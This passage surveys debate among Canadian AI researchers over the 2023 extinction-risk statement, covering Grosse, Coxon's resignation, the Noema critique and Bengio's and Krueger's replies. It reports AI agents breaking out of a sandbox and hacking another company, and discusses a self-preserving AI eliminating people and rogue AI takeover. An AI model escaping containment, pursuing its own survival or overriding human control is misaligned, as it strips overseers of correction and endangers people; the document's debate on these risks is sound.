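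Grosse's absence from the list is no evidence that he disagreed. He could be one of the anonymous signers, many of whom gave Anthropic as their employer. He could also have signed later, since the total had reached 1,324 when the programmer and AI blogger Simon Willison wrote about it a few days afterwards. Most of his colleagues had not signed either. According to a count reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening.

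### The marketing objection

Some critics see AI companies' warnings as advertising. The columnist Brian Merchant argued that for someone in Sam Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves a marketing strategy, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. The Los Angeles Times, in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), quoted him alongside the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who suspected that AI companies might instead be copying social media companies, which had asked for regulation and then got a say in the rules.

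HeraldNet's opinion column *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself* notes that the founders of DeepMind spoke openly about existential danger when they approached investors more than a decade ago, and they got their money. This shows that such warnings don't necessarily put investors off, though it doesn't show that the founders were insincere.

Grosse warned about losing control of AI in September 2021, in his Future of Life Institute profile and his Toronto seminar. This was more than a year before ChatGPT and well before he joined Anthropic, so his job can't explain why he started to worry. He more likely took the job because he was already worried.

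The dates don't rule out every version of the objection. An essay in Undark extends it to AI scientists in general, who can make their work look important by calling it dangerous, and whose laboratories may attract donations if they talk about the distant future. Grosse was an AI scientist in 2021, and he has since won a fellowship for safety research. The dates also don't show what he would have said after 2023 without an Anthropic salary, since an employee can sincerely fear a technology and still avoid remedies that would hurt his company.

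Grosse's public statements since then give some reason to doubt that he holds back much. He supported the demands of the Oxford statement and rejected "Trust us" as a basis for policy. Someone who suspects regulatory capture could argue that registration and audits would hurt small rivals more than Anthropic, and this may be true, but it is hard to see how Anthropic would profit from having to spend a third of its research budget on safety.

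People who don't sell AI also share the worry. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent. If people who give a warning have a motive to exaggerate, that is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the warning is false.

### Coxon's resignation

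In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". He had spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there ..." because they believe no rival would be as careful. Coxon had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks before he resigned, and he urged other researchers to consider whether to keep working quietly or call for different conditions.

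Two of his colleagues largely agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10 percent in this exchange and added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team and was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. He said that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

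These replies count against the marketing objection. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a company would not normally tell investors that it can't reliably control its product. If Coxon and his colleagues are right, Anthropic's staff mean their warnings, and the problem is that they build the technology anyway.

The case for staying depends partly on the employee's work. Coxon trained models, while Grosse works on understanding them and making them safe. His 2023 paper required access to the parameters and training data of a 52-billion-parameter model, which few university researchers could have had. If such research reduces the danger, someone has to do it at a company that has such models.

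But safety research also helps a company sell its models, and a respected professor on the staff makes the company look more trustworthy. The argument that a careful company should stay in front can also lead several companies to race, each believing that it is the careful one. Grosse acknowledged part of this tension on the university podcast, but he has made no known public reply to Coxon. Even if Coxon is right that people who see the danger should stop building the technology, that would be a criticism of Grosse's choice of employer and no reason to doubt that he believed what he signed.

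## How other Canadian machine learning academics responded

At least 19 academics at Canadian universities signed the 2023 statement as "AI Scientists", and ten of them, including Grosse, were at the University of Toronto. The Center for AI Safety listed them with these affiliations:

| University | Signers listed as "AI Scientists" |
|---|---|
| Toronto (10) | Geoffrey Hinton, Sheila McIlraith, Nisarg Shah, Roger Grosse, David Duvenaud, Daniel Roy, Chris Maddison, Tegan Maharaj, Florian Shkurti, Chris McIntosh |
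| British Columbia (3) | Jeff Clune, Alan Mackworth, David Lowe |
| Montréal (1) | Yoshua Bengio |
| Polytechnique Montréal (1) | Foutse Khomh |
| McGill (1) | Timothy O'Donnell |
| Waterloo (1) | Mohamed Elmasry |
| Ottawa (1) | Andre Vellino |
| Manitoba (1) | Witold Kinsner |

The category is broader than machine learning, since it includes Elmasry, an emeritus professor of computer engineering in a chip design group. It also omits some people close to the field. The Center listed Gillian Hadfield, a Toronto law professor with a CIFAR AI chair, and Valérie Pisano, the chief executive of Montreal's AI research institute Mila, under "Other Notable Figures". Krueger, who had the idea for the statement, signed as a Cambridge professor and later moved to the University of Montreal.

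Five Canadian signers, Bengio, Hinton, Hadfield, Clune and Maharaj, went on to co-write *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), published that October. In *Doom, Inc*, an article for the Canadian business news site The Logic, Brownell (2023) summarised the paper's warning that a malevolent superintelligence could take control of financial systems, militaries and supply chains.

### Who was asked

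Nobody can turn these 19 names into a rate of agreement without knowing how many people the organisers invited. If they had asked 11 AI researchers at Toronto, ten signatures would mean near consensus. If they had asked 50, most would have declined or ignored the email. (Both figures are invented.)

Brownell reports that Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, was invited to sign by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, in an email with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brena had signed the institute's pause letter in March, but he declined to sign the extinction statement. He thought extinction distracted from present harms, and he found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19. The institute said it had contacted some people in its own network, so researchers outside such networks may never have been asked to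 sign.

The best-known Canadian academic missing from the list of signatories is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning. He had refused Bengio's request to sign the pause letter, and he guessed that nobody asked him to sign the extinction statement because his answer was obvious. He had read books by Bostrom, Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and told Brownell, "I look for it, and I do not see an argument." The list appears to include no AI scientist from Alberta, although Edmonton is one of Canada's three main centres of AI research. If the organisers skipped people they expected to refuse, some academics are missing because they were never asked. Andrew Barto, one of Sutton's closest collaborators, did sign the statement. He and Sutton shared a Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning.

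The Varsity, the University of Toronto's student newspaper, reported in autumn 2023 that industry leaders, including those at the university, were "almost unanimously sounding the alarm" about an existential threat. The article names three people at Toronto who were worried: Hinton, Hadfield and Monique Crichlow, the executive director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Crichlow said, however, that nobody knows for certain whether AI poses such a threat. The signatures support the newspaper's claim better than its interviews do. Fifteen Toronto professors signed, ten as AI scientists and five as "Other Notable Figures". That is a lot for one university, but the newspaper did not survey the other professors, so it did not establish that they were almost unanimous.

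In June 2023, The Logic made the opposite claim in the headline of *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Snyder, 2023), which said that many of Canada's AI leaders thought the idea "outlandish". The word came from one person, Nicole Janssen, who co-runs the Edmonton company AltaML. The other Canadian critics in the article, Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Mike Murchison of the chatbot company Ada, are also chief executives, so their views are not evidence of what professors thought. Murchison wanted AI policy to focus on productivity as well as safety, as one would expect from someone who sells AI. Even these companies were less united than the headline suggests. Ada's chief product and technology officer signed the statement, and Janssen said that AltaML agreed with it "in principle" but found the wording alarmist, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn “risk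 of extinction from AI”*.

### The Noema essay

Three Montreal academics made the fullest case against the statement in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published in the magazine Noema on 18 July 2023. Blake Richards of McGill and Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of the Université de Montréal all belong to Mila, which Bengio founded. Their co-author, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. The essay says that most of the researchers raising the alarm are probably sincere but have not considered the side effects, and it does not make the marketing objection.

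They accept that flawed AI could kill millions of people, for instance if a government connected it to nuclear weapons. They doubt that a superintelligence would go rogue and kill everyone, but they don't call extinction impossible.

Richards and colleagues argue that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or by changing the environment, and that AI is in no position to do any of these. People supply AI with its electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would therefore need people as people need plants for oxygen, and would want to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. Robotics, they add, was advancing far more slowly than software. A superintelligence could kill on a huge scale only if governments built autonomous weapons of mass destruction. They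 call these steps "checkpoints" because people would see each one coming and could intervene.

This is a good argument against extinction in the near future, but a weaker one against the outcome Grosse described in 2021, in which people lose control. A system that needs human workers has a reason to keep some humans alive, but that need doesn't give it a reason to obey them. Similarly, people need plants but have still cleared a large part of the world's forests.

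The checkpoints also help only if someone stops at them. Bengio had already pointed out in his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that people who depend on an AI's services might resist unplugging it. A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he discussed the slow progress of robotics. He wrote that an AI with the skills of a robotics researcher could speed up that research, and that an AI trying to preserve itself would have a clear incentive to get rid of people once robots could do its physical work. So the last checkpoints could come in quick succession.

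### How likely is too unlikely?

Richards and colleagues compare concern about rogue AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it, however small, outweighs every other problem. They add that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, which could also end humanity, because a strike is improbable.

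Bengio replied in 2024 that the argument for taking extinction risk seriously does not depend on treating the loss as infinite. He cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction-level harm. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in 100 million years, which is a chance of about one in a million per century. If the 5 percent is even roughly right, the AI risk is tens of thousands of times larger, and the asteroid comparison convinces only readers who already think the AI risk is tiny.

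In September 2023, a writer from the AI safety community interviewed all three Mila critics, who said they don't trust the 5 percent figure. Richards compared such surveys to asking paleontologists what colour an extinct dinosaur was. The average of their guesses would look precise, but they don't know the answer. Sridhar also doubted that pooling guesses produces reliable data.

A poll in Bengio's FAQ illustrates their complaint. He asks experts for four probabilities and combines them like this:

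risk = *P*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>)) × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>)

*P*<sub>A</sub> is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a mid-sized company could afford. *P*<sub>B</sub> is the chance that someone then orders it to do something catastrophic, and *P*<sub>C</sub> is the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. If these last two events are independent, the middle part of the formula is the chance that at least one of them happens. *P*<sub>D</sub> is the chance that existing defences would protect people anyway.

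Someone who answers 50, 30, 40 and 80 percent gets a risk of about 6 percent. Raising only the last answer to 98 percent lowers the risk to about 0.6 percent. No one has data to settle whether 80 or 98 is closer, so the result mostly reflects a hunch about untested defences.

Bengio partly agrees. He wrote in 2024 that such probabilities can't be the only basis for policy, though he thinks experts' intuitions carry some information. In the FAQ he also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain", which is a problem for the critics. A paleontologist who has no idea what colour the dinosaur was can't also say it was almost certainly not green. Yet the Noema essay calls extinction by rogue AI "extremely unlikely", which is also an estimate, based on the argument about checkpoints.

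### Attention, regulation and present harms

The essay's practical argument is that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can think about only so many risks, so a new priority draws attention away from current harms such as surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs. Richards and colleagues think a focus on extinction can get in the way of dealing with known harms, but not the other way around. In the interview, Richards said a politician who hears a long list of risks will remember a few, and that extinction will certainly be one of them, displacing something like a warning against using biased models in mortgage decisions.

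Bengio had heard this objection before the essay appeared, and called it very important. He asked whether people should ignore future sea level rise because climate change already causes droughts. In his experience, the publicity about extinction had sped up political discussion of AI regulation as a whole, and had helped efforts to address current harms more than any earlier attempt. He cited recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, then leaders of the United States and Britain, but declarations are easy to make. The critics' mechanism and Bengio's counterexample are both plausible, but neither side measured whether work on bias or surveillance lost money, staff or parliamentary time.

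The two camps are closer on regulation than the tone of the essay suggests. In the interview, the three Mila authors proposed that both camps ask politicians for audits of AI systems, for systems whose workings people can interpret, and for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Bengio also wants audits, and Grosse endorsed them by signing the Oxford statement that October.

Richards and colleagues really conflict with Bengio over open-source AI, and a legislator can't fully satisfy both. A government worried about rogue AI might stop developers from publishing their models, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. Richards and colleagues fear that such a rule would make AI less transparent and help monopolies. Bengio would accept less openness for the most capable general systems. He would like neutral international organisations to develop them without publishing the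 code or the trained parameters.

### The words "global priority"

The Mila critics did not oppose research on extinction risk. Richards told the interviewer that he was glad to have people working on it, with their own conferences and even funding bodies. He objected to making it a global priority like global warming, with contributions from every government and attention from every researcher. He said he would have supported the statement if it had read "Extinction from AI is something that researchers need to consider".

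A signer who read "a global priority" as one priority among many could have agreed with most of what Richards said. Richards read it as a demand to put extinction near the top of the world's agenda. The statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war favours his reading, although governments spent rather little on preventing pandemics before 2020.

The critics also wanted to say "rogue AI takeover" instead of "existential risk". Lajoie said that when he explains why extinction doesn't worry him much, people often bring up other terrible things AI might do, as if he had denied those too. Sridhar had seen people start by discussing an AI with its own goals and then switch to an organisation using a powerful AI. The 2023 statement allows this switch, which makes its claim hard to argue with.

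### The comparison with climate science

The interviewer asked whether, by the critics' reasoning, governments should deal with the damage climate change already does and stop trying to cut emissions. All three said no. They answered that scientists understand how emissions cause warming, and that present emissions are virtually certain to do serious harm later. They added that the remedy for climate change is clear, while AI researchers disagree about whether even a pause would make AI safer.

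Richards thought AI researchers in 2023 were where climate scientists had been in the 1970s, before the data were clear. If the evidence on AI came to resemble the climate evidence of 2000, he would make AI safety a priority. He granted that earlier limits on emissions would have made the present transition easier, but he thought limits imposed too early would have deprived the world of many of the benefits of industry.

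This is the most useful part of the critics' case because it shows roughly what would change their minds. Its weakness is that they assume there will be time to act. Warming builds up over decades, and a country that starts late can still avoid some of the damage. Losing control of AI, as Grosse described it in 2021, might leave no chance to limit the damage. Bengio adds that laws and treaties take years or decades to establish, while nobody knows when AI will match human experts. If he is right, waiting for evidence as good as the climate evidence of 2000 could mean waiting too long. Richards fears that early limits would give up real benefits for nothing, which would happen if Bengio is wrong about the danger.

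Richards expected a collection of specialised AI services to develop before AI agents with goals of their own, but this has already fared badly as a prediction. By 2026 OpenAI's general-purpose agents had broken out of a sandbox and hacked another company, though whether they had goals in the sense he meant is debatable.

### The dispute by 2026

Krueger (2026), by then an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a member of Mila, testified on 2 February to the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons. He said that for most of his time in the field, extinction had been taboo and researchers had feared that raising it would hurt their careers. A researcher had made a similar point in New Scientist a month before the 2023 statement. *Facing AI extinction* (2023) attributes many experts' silence mainly to culture and history, not to good reasons for calm.

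If Krueger is right about the taboo, the Canadian count probably understates how many academics were worried, since some would have kept quiet. Six of the 19 signers were assistant professors, who usually don't have tenure and would have had the most to fear. But a taboo is much weaker once Hinton and Bengio have broken it, and an invitation with their names in the subject line may have attracted junior colleagues who had few strong views. Even before then, the taboo was not absolute, since Grosse's career did not visibly suffer after his 2021 seminar.

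Krueger now asks for much more than the 2023 statement he initiated. He told the committee that superintelligence was about five years away if nobody acted, and that preventing it should be every country's top foreign policy priority. In a written answer the month before, Krueger (2026) had called extinction risk an "overriding priority". The critics in Noema had challenged people who took the risk seriously to say why they didn't want to outlaw the chips that AI runs on, and thought most researchers would reject such a ban. Krueger, who signed the statement, accepts it. He told Parliament that getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them would be one simple way to stop the race, and worth the sacrifice if necessary.

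Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution for AI's biggest safety risks. But Krueger testified three weeks later that nobody should expect any amount of investment to solve the problem of control in the foreseeable future. Both signed the 2023 statement and belong to Mila.

Jacob Tsimerman, the Toronto mathematician who signed as a notable figure, has changed his work because of the risk. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on how AI could lead to the death of all or almost all people. He won a Fields Medal in July 2026, and in September he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he will be its scientific director. The institute will be in the San Francisco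 Bay Area and start its first full research semester in January 2027. It will study what neural networks have learned and how they make decisions, and will skip peer review when review would delay useful results. Be Giant had reported in July that Tsimerman was joining OpenAI, and it is unclear how that plan fits with the new institute.

Tsimerman came from pure mathematics, so his concern about extinction added a researcher to AI safety without taking one from the study of current harms such as biased algorithms. The critics' argument about limited attention applies better to politicians, who have a fixed number of hours in a parliamentary session.

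Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar are not known to have revised or repeated their case since 2023, so it is unclear whether they would still compare AI with the climate science of the 1970s.
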